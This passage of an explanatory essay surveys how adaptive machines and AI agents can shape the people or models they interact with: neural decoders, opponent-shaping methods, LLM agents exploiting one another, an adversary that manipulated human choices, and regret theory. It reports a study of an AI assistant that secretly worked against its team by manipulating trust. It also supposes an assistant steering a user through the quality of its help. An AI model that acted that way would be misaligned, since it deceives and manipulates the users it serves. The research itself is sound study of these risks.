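The likely reason is how the software calculated the shading. It computed the cost at each dot with the machine's action held at its current value, so the display left out the machine's reaction, which a leader needs to know. In the game of Chasnov and colleagues, a person at the Stackelberg point of 0.2 would see on such a display a cost of about 0.051 at the left edge of the grid, much better than her current 0.080. But if she went there and the machine copied her, her cost would be 0.089. Anyone who keeps moving towards the lightest dot plays like the gradient follower in the previous section, who treats the machine as fixed and returns to the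 Nash equilibrium.

Differences in timing may also have contributed. Isa and colleagues recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the grid. If the machine updated once per sample, then at the intermediate settings it adapted less than half as fast with the grid, and a slower machine would also move people towards the Nash equilibrium. Timing could not explain a difference at the fastest setting, where the machine responded fully at every update.

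Extra information about their options doesn't necessarily help people lead. Suppose Ruth's software showed her how a draft would read with more or fewer of her own lines, while keeping the assistant's lines unchanged. She could compare those drafts and still learn nothing about how the assistant would respond to her choice.

### Moving a cursor with the forearm

A faster machine was better for the person in the bar game, but worse in one case from research on neural interfaces. These interfaces use an algorithm called a decoder to turn signals from nerves or muscles into movement commands for a device. The user learns to produce signals that the decoder can read, and an adaptive decoder changes to suit the user, so the two co-adapt.

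Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, describes an experiment in which 14 people moved a cursor by tensing the muscles of one forearm. A sheet of 64 electrodes on the skin picked up the muscle activity, and a decoder turned it into the cursor's velocity. Participants had to follow a target that moved unpredictably around the screen. Each person did 16 five-minute trials, each starting with random decoder settings. A journal version came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and Gillam (2026) briefly describes it in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*.

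About every 20 seconds, the software calculated which decoder settings would have worked best over the previous 20 seconds and moved the current settings part of the way toward them. The slow decoder moved a quarter of the way and the fast one three quarters. After three updates, about a minute, the original settings still had 42% of the weight in the slow decoder and less than 2% in the fast one.

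Tracking improved during trials overall, and it improved more with the slow decoder. Madduri also estimated each user's control strategy, or how they turned what they saw on the screen into muscle activity. These strategies changed less over a trial when the decoder was fast. Tracking was also worse with the fast decoder, which suggests that it wasn't simply sparing users the effort of adapting. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for users to match it.

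Madduri also raises a competing explanation. A decoder that closely fits the last 20 seconds also fits the noise in them, such as a brief change in the user's effort, and some of the harm may come from this rather than from adapting faster than the user. The harm doesn't seem to grow steadily with speed either. In pilot tests, a decoder that moved halfway at each update did about as well as the slow one. Some successful implanted interfaces also adapt rapidly, although their users have generally had more practice. Madduri suggests matching a decoder's speed to each user's rate of learning.

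Speed helped people in one experiment and hurt them in the other, probably because "fast" meant very different intervals in the two. The copying machine finished reacting before the person moved again, so the relation between her action and its reply was stable. The fast decoder changed only every 20 seconds, which is too slow for a user to connect the change with anything in particular that she did, but fast enough to replace most of the decoder before she has learned it. Speed seems to help the person when the machine finishes adapting between her moves, and trouble is more likely when it changes about as quickly as she learns.

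How quickly people learn depends on what they have to learn. Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn (2023) review research on implants in *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* and report that users can compensate for a rotated decoder within tens to hundreds of attempts, largely by aiming differently. Learning takes several days when a new decoder requires patterns of brain activity that the user doesn't already produce. Once users have learned a decoder, they can recall it later, and what they learned resists interference from other tasks. A decoder that changes every 20 seconds might allow the quick kind of learning but prevent the slow kind, which five-minute trials could not have detected.

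Adapting may not be the machine's best option. In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) show that, under the assumptions of their model, a user and decoder that both adapt can't do better than a user who learns as well as possible with the best fixed decoder. Designers who knew enough about the user could therefore choose that decoder at the start and let her do the adapting, which would make the machine a leader in the strict sense. Its leading would help her, since the decoder is designed to move the cursor where she intends. Designers rarely know that much about a new user, which is one reason to let decoders adapt.

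### Effort that the score didn't show

The decoder's objective penalised both tracking errors and large decoder settings, and Madduri also varied the second penalty, setting it either low or high. A high penalty produces a weaker decoder, which moves the cursor less for the same muscle activity. Users partly compensated by working their muscles harder, and their tracking improved about as much as it did under the low penalty.

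This is a clearer case of steering than the effect of decoder speed. Changing a number in the machine's objective changed how hard people worked, and tracking performance alone would not have shown it. The effect on muscle effort was modest and varied from person to person. With the stronger decoder, some people relaxed and kept the cursor at about the same speed, some worked as hard as before and let it go faster, and others did a bit of both. Madduri suggests these differences may reflect personal preferences about effort and speed. If so, the decoder only changed how people could satisfy preferences they already had.

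Such influence could be useful in rehabilitation. Sam Burden, a senior author of the journal paper, told Gillam that an interface might draw out movements or muscle activity that are hard to produce on instruction. A patient who wanted to recover would presumably agree to be steered this way.

### Two learners correcting the same error

Engineers have another reason to worry about learning speeds, because two learners can destabilise each other. If a cursor lands 10 centimetres too far to the right, the user may aim 10 centimetres further left while the decoder also shifts everything 10 centimetres left. The next attempt then lands 10 centimetres too far to the left. If the user and the decoder both overcorrect slightly, the errors grow.

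A simplified model in Madduri's thesis makes this precise. The user and the decoder each have one number to adjust, and both adjust it to reduce the same tracking error. With neither side penalised for effort, and with the remaining constants set to 1, each round multiplies a small error by

1 − 2α_E − 2α_D,

where α_E and α_D are the learning rates of the user and the decoder. If only one of them learns, at a rate of 0.6, the factor is −0.2. The error changes direction but shrinks to a fifth of its size, and it soon disappears. If both learn at 0.6, the factor is −1.4, and the error grows by 40% each round. Either learner would have succeeded alone.

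When Madduri adds a suitably sized effort penalty for both the user and the decoder, the factors become 1 − 2α_E and 1 − 2α_D, so each can learn at any rate between 0 and 1 without destabilizing the other. Without any penalty, many combinations of user and decoder are equally good, and the pair can drift among them.

In the calculation above, the two learning rates are equal, and the trouble comes from the total size of the two corrections. Matching the speeds would therefore not by itself solve the problem, though it is commonly described as a mismatch between learning rates. Madduri's thesis does cite earlier theory and experiments in which decoders worked best within a limited range of rates relative to the user. In the forearm experiment, nothing ran out of control, and people improved even with the fast decoder. But by Madduri's measures, the combination of user and fast decoder was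 further from both stable control and accurate tracking.

### From a bar on a screen to an assistant

All of these experiments assigned people a goal, so they measured steering of people's behaviour, not their preferences. When the machine in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment brought people to 0, they still wanted a small bar and were doing their best to get one.

The experiments also provide little evidence about habits. Randomly swapping left and right kept people from relying on memory. That made sense for testing the theory, but memory is a large part of how people adapt to software. Nobody checked whether participants still behaved differently after the machine was gone. Habits might make Ruth harder to steer, because she would be slow to react to a new rule, or they might make the steering last longer.

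An assistant's developer would have to wait much longer for results. The bar-game machine could test a new rule in 20 seconds because people adapted fully within that time. If Ruth takes weeks to adjust to a new version, each comparison takes weeks, and her job, her colleagues and her mood will change in the meantime. A comparison that ends after a day would measure only her first reaction, much as the second machine measured a push, and might mislead the developer. A company can make up for some of this by testing two versions on many thousands of people at once, but it would learn a rule that works on the average user, whereas the bar-game machine worked with one person at a time.

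Finally, people may not be able to tell when a machine is steering them. Chasnov and colleagues asked participants to rate their own success from −10 (perfect) to 10 (failure). The median rating, across 120 people in six versions of the experiments, was −6. Chasnov and colleagues don't break the ratings down by experiment, so we can't tell whether the people the machine steered felt any different from the rest. In a sense those people were right to be satisfied, since they had found nearly the best action available to them. But they couldn't have known that a machine that simply copied them would have left them with a smaller bar.

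## How can one learner shape another?

In the bar game, a machine that tested changes to its own rule brought people to the point where the machine's cost was lowest. Machine-learning researchers have developed more general methods, called opponent shaping, for one learner to influence how another learns. They mostly use these methods to get programs to cooperate when each maximises its own reward. The "opponent" can be any learner, including a partner with largely the same interests.

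### Looking one step ahead

Let θ1 and θ2 be the adjustable numbers that determine two players' policies, and let V1 and V2 be the players' expected total rewards, which each depend on both policies. Player 1 is a naive learner if it changes θ1 in whatever direction increases V1(θ1, θ2), as if θ2 were going to stay the same.

But player 2 is about to change as well, by some amount Δθ2. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed that player 1 should increase V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) instead. Their method, LOLA, assumes that player 2 is a naive learner, so

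Δθ2 = η ∇₂V2.

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ2, meaning the direction and steepness of the fastest increase, and η is player 2's step size. For small steps, V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) is about V1 + Δθ2 · ∇₂V1. LOLA therefore follows the ordinary gradient, ∇₁V1, plus an extra term:

η (∇₂V1)ᵀ (∇₁∇₂V2)

The factor ∇₂V1 is how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's policy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V2 is how much player 1 can redirect player 2's next step by changing its own policy. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, which arises because ∇₂V1 also depends on θ1. A leader's total derivative has the same form, but it includes the follower's whole adjustment instead of the single learning step used in LOLA.

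The extra term grows with η, so LOLA has more influence over a faster learner. We can see this in the quadratic game behind the bar experiments. Suppose a naive person closes a share η of the gap to her best response in each round. Raising m by one unit raises her best response by a third of a unit, so it raises her next step by η/3. A machine that uses LOLA comes to rest where

(m − h) + (η/3)(2h − m) = 0.

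If the person never adjusts her action, η is 0 and the machine's condition is the same as at the Nash equilibrium, where m is −0.2. If she closes half the gap each round, the machine settles at about −0.145. If she closes all of it, the machine settles at −0.08, the same value it would reach as a Stackelberg leader.

### What the extra term does in the prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually test shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is better in any single round, whatever the other player does. Foerster and colleagues described a player's policy by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

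Two naive learners usually end up defecting. LOLA's extra term counteracts this, because player 1 gains when player 2 learns to cooperate. Player 1 can bring that about by making its own cooperation conditional. For example, it can play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying player 2's last move. Foerster and colleagues counted each round 4% less than the one before. With that discounting, player 2 averages −1.92 if it always defects and −1 if it always cooperates, so it is now in player 2's interest to learn to cooperate.

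Over 50 training runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner faced a naive one, the LOLA learner averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. By the definition used here, the LOLA learner steered the naive one. Both did better than two naive learners playing each other, though the LOLA learner gained more.

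LOLA has to know or estimate the other player's policy, and it works badly when the other player isn't naive. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA players as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape others without having to adapt to being shaped. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each does best by going straight while the other swerves. A LOLA player goes straight to teach the other to swerve. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), each driver scored −100 for a crash, and two LOLA players averaged −85.96.

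### A learning run as a series of moves

Lu and colleagues wanted a method that looks further ahead and doesn't need to know how the other player learns. Their method, M-FOS, treats the other player's learning as part of a larger game in which each move is an entire episode of the ordinary game. The shaper looks at the policies from the last episode, chooses its own policy for the next one, and collects that episode's total reward. The other player also updates its policy between episodes. After 100 episodes, M-FOS adjusts the rule the shaper uses to choose policies, to increase the shaper's reward across the whole run.

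Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the naive learner −2.14. The naive learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the other player was cooperating often enough. It then alternated between defecting and a demanding kind of conditional cooperation, which kept the other player changing its policy without ever catching up. M-FOS also beat LOLA, by −0.73 to −2.09, when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm, but the two scored about the same when they trained it with a standard reinforcement-learning method. They also trained two M-FOS players with naive partners at first, then gradually replaced those partners with each other. The two M-FOS players cooperated and averaged −1.01.

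In M-FOS's inner loop, the shaper's policy can change after every episode, as often as the other player's does. The outer loop changes the rule for choosing that policy only once for every 100 of the other player's updates. This fits the two-timescale result, because M-FOS scores the rule by what happened after the other player had adapted.

M-FOS doesn't match the theorem exactly. Every run of 100 episodes starts with a newly initialised opponent, so M-FOS learns from a long series of new opponents rather than from one fast learner over time. A company that keeps getting new users is in a similar position. The theorem also assumes that the fast learner has practically settled, whereas M-FOS benefits from influencing its opponent before it settles. Lu and colleagues tested an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute its best response before each episode. M-FOS still came out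 ahead, but its average score fell from −0.51 to −0.71. It seems that a learner that adapts only partway can be worse off than one that adapts at once.

### A simpler change to the training signal

LOLA's second derivatives are hard to estimate from samples of play, and M-FOS needs many complete learning runs. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a small change in ordinary policy-gradient training. Such training makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better it turned out for the player than the average action in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage in round t, A1(t), with

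A1(t) + βγ × S(t) × A2(t).

S(t) is the discounted sum of player 1's advantages in earlier rounds, A2(t) is player 2's advantage in the current round, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the shaping. Suppose an action lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and raises player 2's by 1.5, and βγ = 1. If the interaction has gone well for player 1, with S = 2, the result is −1 + (2 × 1.5) = 2, so training makes the generous action more likely. If it has gone badly, with S = −2, the result is −4, and training makes the action less likely. In effect, the shaper rewards a partner who has treated it well and punishes one who hasn't. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy resembled tit-for-tat.

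Duque and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages. Their derivation assumes that the other player tries to maximise its reward and chooses actions more often the more it values them. The method also requires an estimate of what is good for the other player, which they obtained from its actual rewards. Ruth's assistant would have to infer what is good for her from her edits or ratings.

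LOLA and Advantage Alignment don't need a slow outer loop that updates more slowly than the other player, because their formulas include an assumption about how that player responds. M-FOS doesn't make such an assumption, so it needs time to observe how the other player learns. A developer who doesn't know how users will adapt also needs time to observe them.

Most uses of Advantage Alignment so far are cooperative. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied it to simulated companies and investors facing climate risk. Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than the standard training methods it was compared with. But the researchers first had to multiply the effect of spending on climate protection by 70 to create a real conflict between private and common interests in the simulation.

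### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can shape each other. They used copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about two billion parameters. In each round, each model read a description of the game and the last pair of moves, then answered with a single letter. One copy was a naive learner whose weights changed after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper's weights changed only after a trial of five episodes, so each of its updates followed five of the naive learner's. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of the outcomes in the trial.

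In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so both may settle for hare. The researchers also tried a modified prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 instead of 3 when both cooperate.

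| Game | Average when both are naive | Shaper's average | Other model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected almost all the time and the other model kept cooperating. The other model could have raised its average payoff from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. It probably didn't learn this because the shaper withdrew its cooperation gradually, and by the end the other model hardly ever tried defecting. The result was much the same when the other model started by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

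The same method helped the other model in the stag hunt and the modified prisoner's dilemma. The shaper's payoffs were different in those games, so whether shaping harms someone seems to depend mostly on the shaper's objective. But a more generous objective isn't always better. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated and the other model defected at equilibrium.

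To test whether the shaper won because its prompt contained more information, the researchers gave a naive learner similar counts, which restarted with each episode. The counts made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies. In chicken, the model with the counts usually did better at first, but this depended on the two models' initial habits. When the researchers changed the other model's starting point, the model with the counts always got the worse outcome.

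These experiments used tiny games with one-letter moves and a single small model. Real assistants use language, which would let them make promises or explain themselves. It's unclear whether that would make shaping easier or help the other side notice it.

### When quick adaptation happens in context

In those experiments, the other model learned by changing its weights. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a model instead adapts quickly in context and the other player shapes that adaptation.

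They trained small sequence models on the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. In half the episodes, a model faced another learning model, and in the other half it faced a randomly drawn fixed policy. The model was not told which kind of opponent it had. To do well, it had to work out the opponent's policy from the moves so far and switch to a best response within the episode.

Weis and colleagues then froze one model that had learned to do this and trained a second model against it. The second model learned to extort the first, or get it to cooperate on unfair terms. Although its weights were frozen, the first model still adapted within every episode, faster than the second model's weights changed, and the second model exploited this. When two models that had learned extortion trained against each other, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Models from the full mixed training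 also ended up cooperating, but they ended up defecting if the researchers told them who the opponent was or left the fixed policies out of the training.

One model can therefore be a follower in its inner loop and a shaper in its outer loop. The same may be true of Ruth's assistant. When it adjusts to her within a conversation, she can learn to exploit that, for example by complaining about every first draft because the second one is always better. Retraining could, in principle, lead the assistant to respond in ways that take advantage of how she adapts.

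### Shaping people through a model of them

Shaping methods need far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used simulated people for training. They took existing data from 484 people who had done a simple choice task, and fitted a neural network to predict a person's next choice from her earlier choices and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to influence these simulated people before they tested it on real ones.

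In the task, people repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a happy face if the choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people choose one particular square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it couldn't simply reward the target more often.

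The adversary learned to control which rewards people saw. It tended to put a reward on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 new participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. Simulated people had chosen it 76.4% of the time. The outer loop, which trained the adversary's policy, had used only simulated people. The policy stayed fixed during the sessions with real people, but in the inner loop the adversary used each person's choices so far to decide what to do next.

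This changed what people did and probably what they believed about the two squares, but presumably not their preference for happy faces. Dezfouli and colleagues also built successful adversaries for a task that involves holding back a response and for a game in which players exchange money. In the money game, they trained one version of the adversary to produce a fair outcome instead of an unfair one.

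An assistant also has some control over rewards, because it affects how useful its help is each time. If it did its best work when Ruth delegated a whole message and mediocre work when she asked for a small correction, she might conclude that delegating is better in general. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant targeted people's beliefs more directly. It secretly worked against the team it was assisting. It learned a model of how the members' trust changes and used it to influence group decisions in harmful ways.

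### Influence in a shared kitchen

*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) studied influence in a more cooperative setting, a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two players gather ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. The agent learned offline, from recorded games between people, with no practice against a person or a simulator. One set of recordings had 20 ordinary games and five in which one player had an extra goal that the other didn't know about.

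In one version of the task, the agent got double reward if the human delivered the soup. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near its partner, who then dropped an onion and went to serve the soup. This tactic did not appear in the recordings, though people in them had sometimes put plates down and had sometimes picked up nearby ones. Reinforcement learning combined these two behaviors because together they led to a higher reward.

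Hong and colleagues also wanted to influence people's strategies as well as their next action. Soups made only of tomatoes earned double, so an agent could gain by getting its partner to stop using onions. The researchers added a network that summarises the partner's current strategy from recent moves, and trained the agent to use this summary. The agent learned to block the way to the onions until its partner seemed to be heading for the tomatoes, then return to its own work.

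Ten people tested the agents, playing 30 games of 400 steps with each agent in each kitchen. Teams scored higher with the strategy-reading agent than with the alternatives. To check that the improvement came from the human partners, Hong and colleagues also paired every agent with a scripted partner that always picked up onions. All the agents then scored about the same, so the strategy-reading agent apparently wasn't just better at the game.

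The researchers also report that rewards were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. This is weaker evidence of influence, because the first soup takes time to cook and people improve with practice anyway. The test with the scripted partner provides stronger evidence. Even so, the results only show a change of strategy within a short game. They don't show that the change lasted or that people came to like tomatoes more.

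Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the method could do harm if the agent is wrong about what people value. Their agent shared most of its goal with its partner, but it would have blocked the onions just as readily if the partner had wanted to make onion soup.

### Are people too irregular, and too slow, to shape?

People don't seem to follow gradients. In the bar game, a LOLA player that treated people as gradient followers would have predicted their next moves wrongly. But this is mainly a problem for methods that assume a particular learning rule. M-FOS doesn't assume one, and Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to people's actual behaviour. A machine can shape people as long as there is enough regularity in how they respond to its behaviour over time.

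The shortage of data is a more serious obstacle. In one of Lu and colleagues' set-ups, each training batch contained 4,096 learning runs, and the other player updated its policy 100 times in each run. If Ruth takes a week to adjust her habits noticeably, a single run would take almost two years, so nobody could shape her this way using only her own data. A simpler rule needs much less data. The machine in the bar game used ten pairs of short trials, but it had only a single slope to adjust, and an assistant has far more than one number to adjust.

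A company can instead learn from many users at once, and a popular assistant has far more than 4,096. The resulting policy can still respond differently to each user. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned from hundreds of people and then responded to each new person's own history, and the kitchen agent did much the same using a summary of its partner's strategy. An assistant could learn from millions of users how people with different habits tend to respond, and use its memory of Ruth to work out which of them she resembles. It could then tailor its influence to her even though her own data barely affects its weights.

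But having more users doesn't make each one adapt faster, so the company still has to wait for habits to form. It could save time by training on simulated users, but a simulation is only reliable for the kinds of behaviour in its data. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did about six percentage points worse against real people than simulated ones in a very simple task, possibly because the two groups of people differed. The error would presumably be larger if the company used a simulation based on today's assistant to design a very different one.

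To learn to shape people, a model needs both data and a training objective that counts what they do later. Cursor's reward for Tab, for example, depends on whether programmers accept or reject each suggestion, and gives the model no credit for making them more likely to accept suggestions next month. M-FOS learned to shape the other player because its score covered all 100 episodes, including those after the other player had changed.

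## How much can a planning machine gain from a user who learns by trial and error?

The shaping programs, which found their tactics through practice, show that one learner can influence another, but not how much it can gain by doing so. Game theorists have worked out limits on that gain for a simpler case, in which a planner knows both sides' payoffs and thinks ahead, while the other player only learns from experience. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that the planner's gain depends on which mistakes the learner avoids.

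### Two kinds of regret

A learner's regret is how much better it would have done by choosing the best single action every time. If the planner plays a_t in round t, the learner plays b_t, and u is the learner's payoff, then

regret = max over b of Σ [u(a_t, b) − u(a_t, b_t)].

For a no-regret learner, the average regret per round goes to zero (or below) in the long run, whatever the other side does.

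Swap regret is a stricter test. Take all the rounds in which the learner chose a particular action, and ask whether some other action would have done better in just those rounds. Doing this for every action and adding up the improvements gives

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)],

where π is a rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. Ruth might do as well overall as if she had always written three lines, and still find that whenever she wrote two she should have written four.

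Many standard algorithms avoid regret but not swap regret, because they favour whichever action has the highest total payoff so far. Deng and colleagues call such a learner mean-based. If an action's total falls more than γT behind the best one at any point during T rounds, the learner picks it with probability at most γ, which shrinks towards zero as T grows.

Let V be the planner's average payoff in the Stackelberg equilibrium where it leads. Deng and colleagues prove that the planner can get about V per round from any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats. The planner adjusts its Stackelberg strategy slightly so that the learner strictly prefers the intended response, then plays that strategy every round. Any other response earns the learner less, so the share of rounds in which a no-regret learner responds differently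 shrinks toward zero. In the message-writing game, an assistant that always adds six lines would get about 18 per message.

The planner can get more than V against a mean-based learner in some games. It can't against a learner with no swap regret, or against any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. It also can't against a no-regret learner with only two actions, because such a learner has no swap regret either.

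### A record that misleads

Deng and colleagues prove the result about mean-based learners with a small game. The planner chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the planner's payoff first, then the learner's.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(The 0.1 stands for a small positive number that they tie to γ.)

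The planner's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the planner loses 2 per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 when the learner plays Right and always gets 0 when the learner plays Left.

Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the column with the best total so far. The table shows the total each column would have earned the learner, assuming the learner breaks ties in the planner's favor.

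| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next choice | Planner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 750 | −200 | −250 | 0 | Right | 400 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right or Mid | 900 |

From round 501 onwards, Mid is the learner's best response, but Mid did so badly in the first half that the learner doesn't switch to it before the game ends. The planner averages 0.9 per round instead of 0, and the average approaches 1 as the small number shrinks. The learner earns a total of 0, the same as if it had always played Right or always played Mid, so it has no regret. The planner has to stop at about round 1,000, because Mid then has the best record, so the learner would switch to it and the planner would lose 2 per round.

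The same thing can happen to Ruth. Suppose she always writes the number of lines, fractions included, that would have scored best against the assistant's drafts so far. The assistant adds 12 lines to each of the first 200 messages, which leaves readers no attention for anything she writes, so she writes nothing. It adds six lines to each of the next 800. Her best response is now three lines, but she is still responding to the early drafts as well, so she has only reached 2.4 by the end. The assistant averages 20.2 per message, compared with 18 if it had always added six. Ruth averages 5.8 instead of 9, and she has no regret either, because no fixed number of lines would have scored better against the same drafts.

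### How swap regret limits the planner

The planner's strategy would fail against a learner that avoids swap regret. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that such a learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action, covering the rounds in which it played that action. When the learner switches to Right, the record for Right is nearly empty. That record soon shows that Mid would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so the learner moves to Mid and the planner starts losing 2 per round.

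Hartline also bounds the planner's average payoff against an imperfect learner. It is at most V + Cr, where r is the learner's average swap regret and C is a constant that depends on the game. In the matrix game, C is 2. The learner would have gained 450 over the 1,000 rounds by playing Mid whenever it played Right, so r is 0.45, and the planner's average payoff of 0.9 equals the bound.

But C can be very large. In one of Hartline's examples, the follower loses a tiny amount, ε, by doing what the leader wants, while the leader gains 1. If ε is 0.01, C is 100, and an average swap regret of 0.005 can be worth 0.5 per round to the leader. Software users are probably often in this position. Ruth may hardly care which of two default settings she uses, while the choice matters a great deal to the company.

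Hartline notes that avoiding swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation when players have private information or each round has several moves. In such games, full swap regret also takes too much computation to minimise. According to *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (2026), Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in 2025 that efficient algorithms can minimise a related measure, profile swap regret, and that doing so prevents manipulation.

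Having several learners causes another problem. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if every seller avoids swap regret, the owner may still gain by changing its strategy over time. The paper gives algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, but they must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. It also proves that any fast alternative would give a fast way to compute Nash equilibria in general, which researchers believe is impossible. This matters for assistants mainly where users' results depend on each other's choices.

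### Steering with small payments

A planner may also be able to pay people for certain choices. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a mediator must pay to move a group of no-regret learners to a Nash equilibrium that the mediator has chosen.

Suppose Ruth and a colleague each choose between an old and a new document format. The old one is worth 0.5 to each of them whatever the other does. The new one is worth 1 to each if both use it, and 0 to anyone who uses it alone. The mediator offers each of them 0.1 for using the new format, plus another 1 whenever the other person doesn't. The new format is now worth 1.1 either way, so both learn to use it. Once they do, the mediator no longer owes the extra 1 and pays each of them only 0.1.

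With more rounds, the mediator can offer a smaller bonus. Zhang and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the average payment and the amount of play away from the target both shrink towards zero, at a rate of T^(−1/4) for typical learners. This is slow enough that, for two players whose regret is √T, the guarantee after a million rounds is only that both quantities are below 0.18. The total payment also has to keep growing, because once a fixed budget ran out, the players could go back to the old format without building up much regret.

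Payments that shrink to nothing can move a group from one convention to another, but they can't make a single user act against her own interests for long, because an equilibrium with only one player is her best action.

The mediator in this work knows everyone's payoffs, but *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a mediator can learn them. Suppose Ruth values option A 0.3 more than option B. The mediator keeps adjusting its payments to make her total reward as small as possible, paying less for whatever she tends to choose. The average payment for B settles at 0.3 more than the average for A, which reveals her preference. Raising the payment for B until she switched would be unreliable, because her choices also depend on earlier payments. An assistant doesn't usually pay its users, but giving faster or better help with some requests could have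 a similar effect.

Without payments, learning about the user can be much harder. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which a planner needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially many against a learner with no swap regret. The mean-based learner can be harder to study even though it is easier to exploit, because its choices still depend on earlier rounds and so can obscure how it would respond to the planner's current strategy.

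### Which kind of learner are people?

A planning machine can exploit people by first building a good record with them. Dezfouli and colleagues had people play a ten-round money game with a machine. In each round, the person received 20 units and could send some to the machine. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent, and the machine decided how much to return. A machine trained to maximise its own earnings returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to send more. It then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round.

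But people probably don't weigh their whole history equally, as a mean-based learner does. In *Recency, Records and Recaps*, Fudenberg and Peysakhovich found that models which heavily discount the past best explained people's choices in a simple buying problem, and that showing people a record of past outcomes did little to help. In *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, a reward made people more likely to choose the same screen location again, even though location was irrelevant. The estimated effect fell from 0.15 after one trial to 0.08 after two and an uncertain 0.03 after three.

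A short memory would protect people from the trick in the matrix game. A learner who counted only the last ten rounds would play Right for just four or five rounds after the planner switched to Bottom, then move to Mid. The planner would gain at most 10 before it began to lose.

However, a learner with a short memory may not avoid regret at all, in which case the upper limits don't apply. In an extreme example from Hartline, an opponent can predict exactly which of two options a learner will choose, and puts the reward on the other one every time. The learner earns nothing, although one of the options would have paid off at least half the time. Real people are less predictable, but they do have some regret. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) describes an auction experiment in which bidders' regret fell with experience to about 15%, but stayed substantial for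 some types of player.

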